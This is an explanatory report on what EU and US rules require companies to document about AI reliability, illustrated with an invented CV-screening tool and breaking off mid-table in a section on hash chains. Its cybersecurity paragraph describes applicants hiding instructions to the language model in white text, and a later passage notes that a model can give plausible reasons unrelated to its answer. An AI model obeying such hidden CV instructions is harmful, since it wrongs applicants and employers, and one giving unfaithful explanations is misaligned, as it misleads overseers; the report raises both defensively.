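# What Regulators Require Companies to Document About the Reliability of AI Systems

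## What the documents are for and who must keep them

Companies that build or use AI in areas such as hiring, lending and medicine increasingly have to keep written evidence that their systems work, in the form of design files, test results, automatic logs, records of changes and reports of failures. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The United States has no equivalent statute. Duties there come from state laws and the agencies that supervise particular industries, and companies may also follow nonbinding federal guidance.

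### Why regulators inspect documents

An authority cannot watch every AI system run. Software that sorts job applications can process thousands a day for hundreds of employers. Even an inspector who did watch would often learn little. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says that people often cannot find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell, for example, whether it put a job applicant at an unfair disadvantage.

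Regulators therefore require the company to gather evidence as it works, and they read it when they need it. EU lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 71* page, that authorities need to know how a system was developed and how it performs throughout its life so that they can trace its history, check it against the law and monitor it in use.

The company under inspection writes most of the evidence, which is an obvious weakness. Inspection powers partly make up for this. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises certain AI systems, can enter business premises, copy data and records, order a company to retain documents, and fine it for misleading answers, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text of the July amendments. These powers help when a company hides things, but much less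 when it tested honestly but badly, or when nobody outside the company knows how to check a test result. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) found few concrete mappings from the Act's general requirements to checks an assessor could carry out.

### A CV-screening tool

The duties are easier to follow through an invented but ordinary example, in which a software company (the vendor) sells a tool that reads CVs and sorts the applicants for a vacancy into "interview" and "reject". The vendor pays another company for access to the tool's language model, which the vendor did not train. The model is general-purpose, meaning that it can do many tasks and developers can build it into many products. The vendor's customers are employers in the EU and in Colorado.

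The AI Act classifies this as a high-risk AI system. The Act imposes its strictest product duties on systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III and on systems that are safety parts of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as an AI component in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III covers employment tools, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.

The EU calls the vendor a "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The employers are "deployers" because they use the system in their own work. Colorado also says "deployer" but calls the vendor a "developer". The vendor must do most of the paperwork, but the company that trained the language model knows things about it that the vendor cannot observe. The EU Act requires those two companies to specify in a written agreement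 what information and technical access the vendor will get.

### Accurate on average and still unreliable

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a defined set of cases, or another stated measure of correctness. Reliability is how consistently a system does its intended job under stated conditions over a stated period. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose the vendor takes 100 CVs for which a panel of recruiters has already agreed on the right answer. The tool gets 90 of them right on Monday. On Thursday the vendor runs the same CVs again without changing anything, and the tool gets 90 right. A test report would give 90% accuracy on both days, even though Monday's ten errors and Thursday's ten errors fell on different applicants. Because the tool has only two possible answers, those 20 applicants, one in five, got opposite answers on the two days.

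A rival tool that made the same ten errors on both days would have the same accuracy and no reversals. It would still be wrong about ten people, but its maker could find the cause and correct it. A buyer or inspector who sees only the accuracy figure cannot tell which of the two tools it describes.

Averages can also hide a bad week. If the tool handles the same number of CVs each week and is right 98% of the time for three weeks and 66% in the fourth, its accuracy over the four weeks is 90%.

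Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change, or when errors occur. If the vendor feeds in the same 100 CVs as phone photographs instead of text files and the tool now gets only 70 right, the tool is accurate on text but not robust to a change of format. The preamble to the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and "poor robustness or accuracy" among the risks specific to AI. Much of the difficulty with these documents lies in getting from a named risk to a way of measuring it.

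### Four kinds of document

Some documents exist before anyone buys the system. The main one in the EU is the technical file, the set of documents a provider must draw up to show that a high-risk system meets the Act. National authorities read it, as do notified bodies, the outside organisations that EU states designate to check systems. If the vendor had run its Monday and Thursday tests, the results would belong in this file.

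The next kind of document is the log, a record of events that the system writes automatically while it runs. The Act requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of keeping logs throughout their lifetime. Logs are valuable because nobody writes them to persuade a reader and because, unlike test reports, they can record what happened to a particular applicant at a particular time. Either the vendor or the employer may hold the logs, depending on who controls them.

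People write change records, monitoring results and incident reports later, after something has changed or gone wrong. These documents matter more for AI than for most products. If the model company replaces its language model with a newer version in March, the 90% in the vendor's file is out of date until someone repeats the test. The provider must also plan how it will collect data on the system's performance in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The plan goes into the technical file, so the vendor commits before release to producing more documents later.

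Customers and the public also get documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the Act requires every high-risk system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". An employer will normally see these instructions but not the technical file. In Colorado, an employer that decides against an applicant must explain the tool's role to them in plain language within 30 days of the decision.

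All of this can be called a reliability record, meaning the full set of evidence behind a claim that a system is reliable. No single reader is likely to see all of it, because the vendor has the tests, an employer may have the logs, and the model company knows when the model changed.

### Proof before sale in the EU, a patchwork in the US

The AI Act treats a high-risk system as a product. Before a provider may sell a system in the EU, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act. A provider can gain a legal presumption of compliance by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to supply the detail behind a law.

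Many systems can be sold without an outsider first reading the technical file. Among the uses in Annex III, the European Union currently uses notified bodies only for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. The vendor of the CV tool must have its technical file ready before the first sale, but it carries out the assessment itself.

American rules mostly apply later, or through an existing relationship between a regulator and an industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, with sections on testing, performance monitoring, and documentation and auditability. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* says the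 order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

State laws fill some of the gaps left by sector regulators. Colorado will require developers to give deployers technical documentation for tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters from 1 January 2027, according to the official summary of the state's new law (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Both developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. The state's attorney general enforces the law after a suspected violation and does not approve products in advance. California's rules on automated decisions start the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, while Colorado's law also covers tools that guide or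 assist a decision, if they affect the outcome.

The rest is guidance. The best-known example is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. Of its four functions, "govern" covers an organisation's risk management as a whole, while "map", "measure" and "manage" can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. The framework's executive summary lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It also warns that the data behind a system can change over time, sometimes unexpectedly, and alter how the system works, which is a good reason not to rely on a single test before release.

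A vendor that closely followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would produce many of the documents the EU requires, but the framework alone gives no authority the power to demand them. NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which concerns whether a system works.

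### The 2026 amendment and the timetable

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They published one harmonised standard in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

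The amendment postponed the deadline for Annex III systems, including the CV tool, by sixteen months. It also reduced some of the paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps" may now complete a simplified version of the technical file on a Commission form, which notified bodies must accept. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes small mid-caps, a new category, as larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and limits on turnover or assets. The Commission can no longer impose a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary one.

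Colorado's date is a little less firm than the EU's. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave the start date as 1 January 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delayed it. The state's draft rules of 6 October kept that date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the final rules would arrive only shortly before businesses had to obey them.

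| Date | Place | What applies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2023 | US | NIST's voluntary framework becomes available | NIST |
| 1 August 2024 | EU | AI Act enters into force | European Union |
| 2 February 2025 | EU | General provisions and the first bans on certain uses | European Parliament |
| 2 August 2025 | EU | Duties for general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies | European Parliament |
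| 27 July 2026 | EU | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force | European Union |
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Most remaining rules, without the main high-risk duties | European Parliament |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Future of Life Institute |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado | Developer documentation, three-year records, consumer notices | Colorado General Assembly |
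| 1 January 2027 | California | Rules on automated decisions under the state's privacy law | Zweifel-Keegan |
| 2 September 2027 | EU | Deadline for Commission guidance on post-market monitoring plans | Future of Life Institute |
| 2 December 2027 | EU | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including CV screening | Future of Life Institute |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products | Future of Life Institute |
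| 2 August 2030 | EU | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Future of Life Institute |

Colorado's duties apply to the vendor eleven months before the EU's. The EU's high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules' start date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before that date. If the vendor sells its first EU licence in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can still sell the same tool to new private employers in 2029 without ever writing a technical file.

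Software built on someone else's language model seldom stays the same for two years, so the exception may be short-lived. Replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change, but the amendment doesn't list examples that would confirm this. Until the question is settled, a vendor that wants to avoid the paperwork has a reason to delay design changes, including ones that would make the tool more reliable.

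## The technical file under the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, Article 11 of the AI Act requires a vendor to have a technical file before it sells the CV-screening tool to an EU employer, unless the vendor can rely on the exception for older systems. Annex IV lists what the file must contain. The July 2026 amendment changed who may use a shorter version but did not change the list.

Article 11 requires the file to give national authorities and notified bodies enough information, "in a clear and comprehensive form", to check that the system meets the Act. The provider must keep the file up to date, including when the system changes after launch. A manufacturer whose AI is part of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device, writes one file covering both laws. The European Commission's *Article 11* page adds that the Commission can amend Annex IV when technical progress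 requires different information.

### The nine parts of the file

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial compilation of the amended Act, sets out the nine parts of Annex IV in full. Some parts require numbers, which an outsider can check by repeating a test. Others require descriptions, which a reader can compare with the system, or justifications, which a reader can only judge as convincing or not.

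| Part of Annex IV | What the provider must supply | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, links to other software and hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Description |
| 2(a) and (c). Development and architecture | Development steps, use of other companies' pre-trained models, how the components fit together, computing resources | Description |
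| 2(b). Design | General logic, main choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, expected output quality, trade-offs | Description and justification |
| 2(d). Data | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning of the training data | Description |
| 2(e). Human oversight | An assessment of what people need in order to supervise the system | Justification |
| 2(f). Planned changes | Changes decided in advance, and how the system will still comply after them | Description |
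| 2(g). Tests | Procedures, test data, metrics, test logs, all signed and dated test reports | Numbers and description |
| 2(h). Cybersecurity | Measures in place | Description |
| 3. Performance and limits | Expected accuracy overall and for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, input requirements | Numbers and description |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Why the performance metrics suit this system | Justification |
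| 5. Risk management | The process for finding and reducing risks | Description |
| 6. Changes made | Relevant changes by the provider over the system's life | Description |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's own solutions where it applied none | List or description |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the signed declaration | Signed statement |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider will evaluate performance in use, with the monitoring plan | Description |

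Annex IV requires numbers only in the entries on tests and performance. It sets no pass mark for these numbers, such as a minimum accuracy, and does not specify how many test cases or repeat runs are needed. The words "reliable" and "consistent" do not appear in the annex.

The technical file must cover consistency, but the requirement is indirect, and a provider working down the Annex IV list could easily miss it. The entry on tests must include the metrics for every requirement in the same section of the Act. One of those requirements, in Article 9, is that testing must ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", so the vendor's Monday and Thursday runs belong in the file.

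### What the descriptions are worth

The intended purpose, stated in the opening section of the file, is important because a claim of reliability means little unless the provider says what the system is for and the conditions in which it will be used. The Act's definition of intended purpose also covers sales and promotional material. If the vendor's brochure offers the tool for hiring nurses but every test CV came from a shop worker, an inspector can find the gap by comparing the brochure with the file. The version number is just as necessary, because a test result applies only to the version tested.

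In the entry on development, the vendor must disclose that it built on another company's language model and how it adapted that model. Readers can then work out which results might change even if the vendor does nothing. The entry on later changes covers only those "made by the provider", meaning the vendor, so it does not cover the model company's replacement of the model. A careful vendor would record the replacement anyway, because the general description must list the versions of relevant software and the whole file must stay current. Changes the vendor plans in advance, such as monthly retraining, go into a separate entry, and the file must include the test reports for those too.

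The design entry can expose a weakness that no test score would reveal. If the vendor tuned the tool to agree with employers' past decisions, high accuracy would mean only that it imitates recruiters well, not that it finds people who can do the job. The vendor has to write down what the system optimises for and the assumptions behind that choice, so an inspector can at least dispute them.

Article 10 requires training and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Labelling is the hard part for a CV-screening tool, because recruiters can reasonably differ about who deserves an interview. If the recruiters who labelled the test CVs disagreed about one in ten of them, a score of 97% partly measures agreement with whoever settled the disputes. A good entry on data would include that disagreement rate, although the Act requires only a description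 of the labelling procedure.

The human oversight entry has a similar gap. The provider must assess what people need to understand the system's output and step in when it goes wrong, and Article 14 mentions the tendency to over-rely on a machine's answer. But even a thoughtful assessment can contain no evidence that recruiters catch errors. The vendor could get that evidence by planting known wrong rejections among real ones and counting how many the recruiters reverse, but Annex IV does not require such a test.

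Cybersecurity also affects reliability here. An applicant could hide an instruction to the language model in white text on a white page, and a tool that followed it would give a wrong result, however well it had scored on CVs without hidden instructions. A list of protective measures is more useful if the vendor has tried this attack and included the results.

### Tests, metrics and thresholds

The test logs and test reports are the best evidence in the file. The responsible people must sign and date each report, so an authority can see whether the test came before the sale and whom to question about it. The entry requires "all" test reports, so a vendor that ran ten tests and was satisfied with only one must include the other nine reports too. The vendor could still avoid writing reports on the bad runs, in which case the test logs may be the only sign that those runs took place.

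Annex IV requires the provider, in a single line, to explain why its metrics are appropriate, but the explanation deserves more space. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 50 of them are suitable. A tool that rejected everybody would be right about 950 people, an accuracy of 95%. The provider therefore needs a second figure, the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, which here would be 100%.

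The risk management entry comes closest to setting a pass mark. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The provider chooses the threshold and, because it assesses its own tool, also judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Setting the threshold before testing still constrains the provider by preventing it from lowering it after seeing the score. A reader should check that the file dates both the threshold and the test.

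The other entries provide less evidence about how the tool performs. A provider must list the harmonised standards it applied or, if it applied none, describe its own solutions in detail. Most of the standards are still in development, so a vendor drafting its file today would have to write the detailed description for most requirements. The declaration of conformity is a statement that the system complies, signed by a named person and issued under the provider's sole responsibility. It adds no evidence about performance, but makes blaming a supplier later harder for the company. The monitoring plan produces no evidence until the tool is in use.

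### A weak entry and a strong one

In the file for the CV tool, a weak entry on performance might read like this:

> The system achieves 90% accuracy on a representative set of CVs. Performance is consistent across applicant groups. Accuracy may be lower for poor-quality CVs.

Even if every sentence is true, an inspector could not tell which version the vendor tested, what counted as a correct answer, or how many CVs the vendor used. The sentence about groups also omits the accuracy figures for each group that Annex IV requires.

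A strong entry for the same tool, also with invented figures, would be longer and less flattering:

> The vendor tested version 3.2 of the tool on 6–10 September 2027, using 2,000 CVs for shop and warehouse jobs in Ireland and the Netherlands, none of which it had used in development. Three recruiters labelled 600 of the CVs "interview" and 1,400 "reject". On the first run, the tool matched the recruiters' labels for 1,800 CVs, or 90% (margin of error 1.3 percentage points). It rejected 90 of the 600 suitable applicants (15%) and selected 110 of the 1,400 others (8%). The vendor ran the same CVs on five days, and the tool's answer varied between days for 64 applicants (3.2%). Accuracy was 82% for the 250 applicants with a career break of more than a year (margin of error 4.8 points) and 91% for the other 1,750. When the vendor entered 200 of the CVs again as phone photographs, the tool got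 140 right (70%), and the instructions for use exclude photographs. The thresholds, set on 1 September 2027, were at least 88% accuracy overall, at least 80% for each group, and no more than 16% of suitable applicants rejected. Version 3.2 met all of them. The head of testing signed this record on 13 September 2027.

Both entries give a headline figure of 90%, but the strong one adds details that mostly give readers grounds for objection. An inspector could point out that, with only 250 CVs in the career-break group, the true accuracy could plausibly be 77%, below the vendor's own threshold. The inspector could also ask why the vendor considers it acceptable to reject up to 16% of suitable people, or why there are no figures by sex or age. An employer hiring engineers in Poland would see that the test has almost no relevance to its vacancies.

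Annex IV clearly requires some of this, including the group figures, the metrics and the signed reports. It does not mention margins of error or repeated runs. An authority could reject the weak entry for lacking the information needed to assess the tool, but would have more trouble insisting on five runs instead of one. Nobody knows how strict authorities will be, because the duty has not yet taken effect.

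### What employers receive

Article 13 lists what the vendor must put in the instructions for use, which employers read instead of the technical file. The vendor must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it has tested and that an employer can expect, along with the metric used for each. It must also list any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

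The file must also cover daily use, including the human oversight measures, the hardware, maintenance and software updates the system will need, its expected lifetime, and any changes the provider had planned at the time of the first assessment. Where relevant, the provider must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

For the CV tool, the central passage might run as follows:

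> For shop and warehouse jobs, the tool is expected to agree with experienced recruiters on about 90% of CVs. It will reject about one suitable applicant in seven. Users should not upload photographs of CVs. A recruiter should read every rejected CV that has a career break of more than a year.

An employer can act on each of those sentences, but the vendor has some room to leave out the awkward ones. The instructions have to include accuracy for particular groups only "when appropriate", while Annex IV requires the same figures in the technical file without that qualification. A vendor might argue that the 82% figure for people with career breaks belongs only in the file. That would be a poor argument for a hiring tool, because an employer cannot watch for a weakness it doesn't know about.

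The declared level must be the accuracy that "can be expected", so an employer can test it as a prediction. Suppose the employer asks its own recruiters to check 200 of the tool's decisions, and they agree with only 160, or 80%. The gap between that figure and the declared level is too wide to be due to chance. It may arise because the employer's vacancies differ from those in the vendor's test, but then the instructions should have described the test's limits.

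Authorities can compare the instructions with the technical file because the file must include a copy of them. The vendor must also submit the instructions electronically when it registers the tool in the EU database of high-risk systems. The Act waives this requirement for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems.

### Ten years of storage

Under Article 18, the vendor must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after it puts the system on the market. The same period applies to its quality management documents, its declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body. A vendor based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the file available for the same ten years. Banks and other financial institutions store the file with the records they already keep under financial services law.

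Start-ups often close within ten years. Under the Act, each member state decides how the documents will remain available if a provider goes bankrupt or stops trading, so the rules may differ between, say, Ireland and Germany.

The minimum retention period for logs is much shorter, at six months. An authority investigating a rejection from four years earlier may therefore find all the test reports but no record of the rejection.

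The vendor could delete the test data too. Annex IV requires information about the test data and its main characteristics, but Article 18 does not require the vendor to keep the data itself. CVs are personal data, so data protection law may require the vendor to delete them anyway. An inspector in 2035 could then have a careful description of the 2,000 CVs but no way to repeat the test.

The ten years may also run out while people are still using the tool. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a provider makes a system available in the EU. If the period runs from the tool's first sale in January 2028, the vendor could discard the file in January 2038, even if some employers bought the tool only the year before.

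### The simplified form

The original 2024 text of Article 11, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, let small and medium-sized companies supply the Annex IV information "in a simplified manner" and required the Commission to produce a form for this. The July amendment extended the option to small mid-caps.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the simplified form, and neither version of the law sets a deadline. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance planned for 2026, which includes help for smaller firms with quality management but not the form. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, does not list a simplified form among the latest official developments either.

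The European Commission is also drafting a questionnaire for certain deployers, who must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. It opened a consultation on the draft on 16 November, and comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The questionnaire does not help a small vendor write a technical file.

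A firm that chooses the simplified route must use the Commission's form, so until that form exists, a small vendor that wants to prepare early has to work from the full list in Annex IV.

It is also unclear how much work the form will save. The law lets small firms supply the elements of Annex IV more simply but does not remove any of them. Notified bodies must accept the form, but the CV vendor assesses its own tool, so this does not help it. A national authority can still make a reasoned request for all the information needed to show that the tool complies. A vendor that had only ticked a box for "tested for accuracy" would then need the test reports.

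### What it costs and whether that is proportionate

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission puts the extra cost of compliance for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. This figure is secondhand, from a news site, and deserves some caution. It covers compliance in general, including the technical file, but excludes work a company would have done without the Act. A vendor that already tests its tool and keeps the reports should therefore pay less than one that starts from nothing. The range does not separate the cost of testing from the cost of writing.

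A rough calculation for the strong entry suggests that testing could account for a large share of the cost. If three recruiters each spend two minutes on each of 2,000 CVs, they need 200 hours in total. At an assumed €50 an hour, the labels alone cost €10,000, which is between a quarter and two fifths of the Commission's estimate, and a simpler form would not reduce that cost.

A vendor with many customers can also bear the cost per system much more easily. The Commission's range comes to about €48 to €81 per employer if it is spread over 500 employers, but €4,770 to €8,080 if it is spread over five, which could be more than a small employer would pay for the tool.

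EU lawmakers accepted part of the complaint about burden. When it proposed the amendment in 2025, the European Commission warned that delays to standards and guidance could significantly raise costs for businesses and public authorities and slow innovation. The preamble to the final law, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, describes the burden as "heavier than expected" and attributes this to the same delays that led lawmakers to postpone the deadlines. It adds that small mid-caps face administrative difficulties similar to those of smaller firms. Lawmakers did not shorten Annex IV, and none of these statements is a finding that it is too long. In June 2026, the European Parliament described the changes as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions.

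Defenders of the Act can also point to how few systems it covers. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The estimate dates from when the Commission was preparing its original proposal, so it may no longer hold. Even if it does, a small company whose only product is a hiring tool would still have to meet the Act's requirements.

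Critics on the workers' side think the simplification has already gone too far. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person, with no record to show the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They mainly object to the removal of machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, for which the Commission has until August 2028 to supply a replacement, so the example does not count directly against the simplified form. It does show that a driver may have to answer for an accident when the manufacturer has saved money by keeping fewer records.

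In hiring, too, a wrongly rejected applicant loses as much whether the vendor employs 20 people or 2,000, and a very small software company can screen a large number of people. Because eligibility for the simplified form depends on company size, a vendor with 20 staff could use it for a tool that sorts a million CVs a year, while a company with 800 staff could not, even if its tool sorted only 5,000.

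## Event logs and audit trails

When the CV-screening tool rejects an applicant, an investigator has to consult the logs, rather than the technical file, to find out what happened to that person's CV. Logs become an audit trail when an outsider can link them to the right system versions and human decisions to reconstruct what happened and why. The AI Act requires logs but leaves most of the detail to two unfinished standards and the vendor.

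### What Article 12 requires

The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires every high-risk system to support automatic logging for three purposes. The first is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The second is to support the provider's post-market monitoring, and the third is to let deployers monitor the system in use.

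The vendor needs to know, for example, if an employer starts uploading phone photographs of CVs, because the instructions exclude photographs. The share of rejections that recruiters overturn would help both the vendor and the employer with monitoring.

For most systems, Article 12 does not list the events or fields that must be logged. If the vendor of a hiring tool recorded only start-up times and crashes, the tool would have automatic logging in a limited sense, but an authority could fairly object that those logs can't be used to monitor it.

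The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, say, their faces with a database. The wording, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, requires these systems to record at least:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
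- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The Act normally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, so the last field lets an inspector check that they did.

The third field covers only matches. Suppose a camera compares 10,000 passers-by with a watchlist and reports 12 matches. An inspector could use the logs to find out how many of the 12 were wrong, but not how many people on the list walked past unnoticed. The limit protects the privacy of the other 9,988 people but leaves the system's miss rate out of the compulsory record.

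### Six months, for whoever controls the logs

The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change that period. Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19, banks and other financial institutions that are providers keep their logs and technical file with their financial services records.

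Who controls the logs depends on how the vendor delivers the tool. If it runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will usually hold the record of each output. But if recruiters accept or overturn the results in the employer's own recruitment software, the employer holds the record of the human decision. Nobody can match the two records unless both systems store the same reference number.

The company that supplies the language model may also have logs, but these two articles do not require it to keep them because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the CV tool.

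### Two standards, both still drafts

The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is writing prEN 18229-1, which covers logging under Article 12 of the AI Act. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing ISO/IEC 24970, a more technical standard on the same subject. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the European standard builds on the international one and adds the link to the Act needed for a presumption of conformity.

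Neither standard appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Smith reported on 5 June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment (the enquiry stage). Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, still showed both as under development in July. A catalogue of European standards gives publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the vendor's duties begin, and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970.

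To save time, CEN and its counterpart for electrical standards, CENELEC, decided that an AI standard may skip its final vote after a positive enquiry (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If the logging standard takes this route, its first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

### Choosing what to record

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If a recruiter is expected to open a rejected CV and never does, that is an event. A programmer could easily overlook it, because software usually logs what people do.

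ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft that may differ from the final version, describes log entries that can contain a time, a source, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. The entries can come from routine operation, automated monitoring (for instance, a check for unusual inputs) or human oversight.

Both drafts make the choice of events depend on risk. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the company must consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which detected events are relevant, and which relevant events to log. It must justify its criteria in the technical documentation.

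For the CV tool, the vendor might start from the lower accuracy it found in testing for people with career breaks. The danger is that the tool rejects a suitable person with a career break and no recruiter reads the CV. CEN's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person is aware of it, so an applicant who never learns why they were rejected still counts as harmed. To detect this, the tool has to record the rejection, the career break and whether anyone opened the CV within, say, three days.

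This method works for failures that the vendor has thought of. ISO/IEC concede in their introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. CEN's draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which should help, but adding a field later does not recover information the tool has already failed to record.

The ISO/IEC draft requires companies to document their retention policies and what the system does when, for example, the log runs out of memory. The second requirement matters because a system that overwrites old entries without warning could lose its records during a busy week, when errors are most likely. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, adds that the company must decide who can read, write or delete entries. Outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can keep the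 data secure and delete it once they no longer need it.

### One record from the CV tool

Suppose an employer in Dublin is hiring warehouse staff in March 2028. A good record of one decision might contain the following, all of it invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of output | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Vacancy | Warehouse operative, Dublin, reference 2071 |
| Tool version | 3.2 |
| Language model version | Release of 11 February 2028 |
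| Prompt version | 17 |
| Input reference | Application 5520, text file, with a digital fingerprint of the CV |
| Output | Reject |
| Confidence | 0.71 |
| Human action | Recruiter 14 opened the result at 10:58:40 and confirmed it at 10:58:43 |

The prompt is the set of standing instructions that the vendor sends to the language model with each CV. It needs a version number because a small change in wording can change the model's answers.

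The most useful line in the entry is probably the one on the language model, because it shows that the model was released after the September 2027 test in the technical file. An inspector can discover this only if the model company gives each release its own name. If the vendor always requests "the latest model", the entry will look the same before and after the model changes.

| Question | Can a reader answer it from this record? |
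|---|---|
| Which versions processed the CV? | Yes, if the version names are accurate |
| Was this a job the vendor had tested the tool for? | Yes, by comparing the vacancy with the technical file |
| Did a recruiter confirm the rejection? | Yes |
| Did the recruiter read the CV? | No, but three seconds makes it unlikely |
| Why did the tool reject the applicant? | No |
| Was the rejection correct? | No, a qualified person has to judge the CV |
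| Would the tool reject the same CV again? | No, someone has to run it again |
| Is the tool less accurate for people with career breaks? | No, that takes many records and independent judgements |

Adding an explanation from the language model would not establish why the tool rejected the applicant, because a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. To run the CV again, the investigator needs the CV itself and the February release, which the model company may have withdrawn.

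The confidence figure is also less informative than it looks. Suppose experts independently judge 400 rejections that the tool made with a confidence of about 0.71, and they agree with 240. The tool was right 60% of the time rather than 71%, so recruiters should trust these scores less.

Logs are much better evidence of reliability when many are analysed together. Some applicants send the same CV twice for the same vacancy, and the fingerprints let the vendor find those pairs without reading the CVs. If the vendor found 600 such pairs, each processed by the same versions of everything, and the two answers differed in 48, the rate would be 8%, against the 3.2% in the technical file. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because the vendor's test ran each CV five times, which gave the answer more chances to change. The vendor would have good reason to investigate, based on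 real applications and without running another test.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

The company that holds a log may be tempted to edit it after a complaint. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, while changing one character produces a completely different one. With a good function, nobody has a practical way to find another text with the same fingerprint.

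In a chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint of text and previous fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
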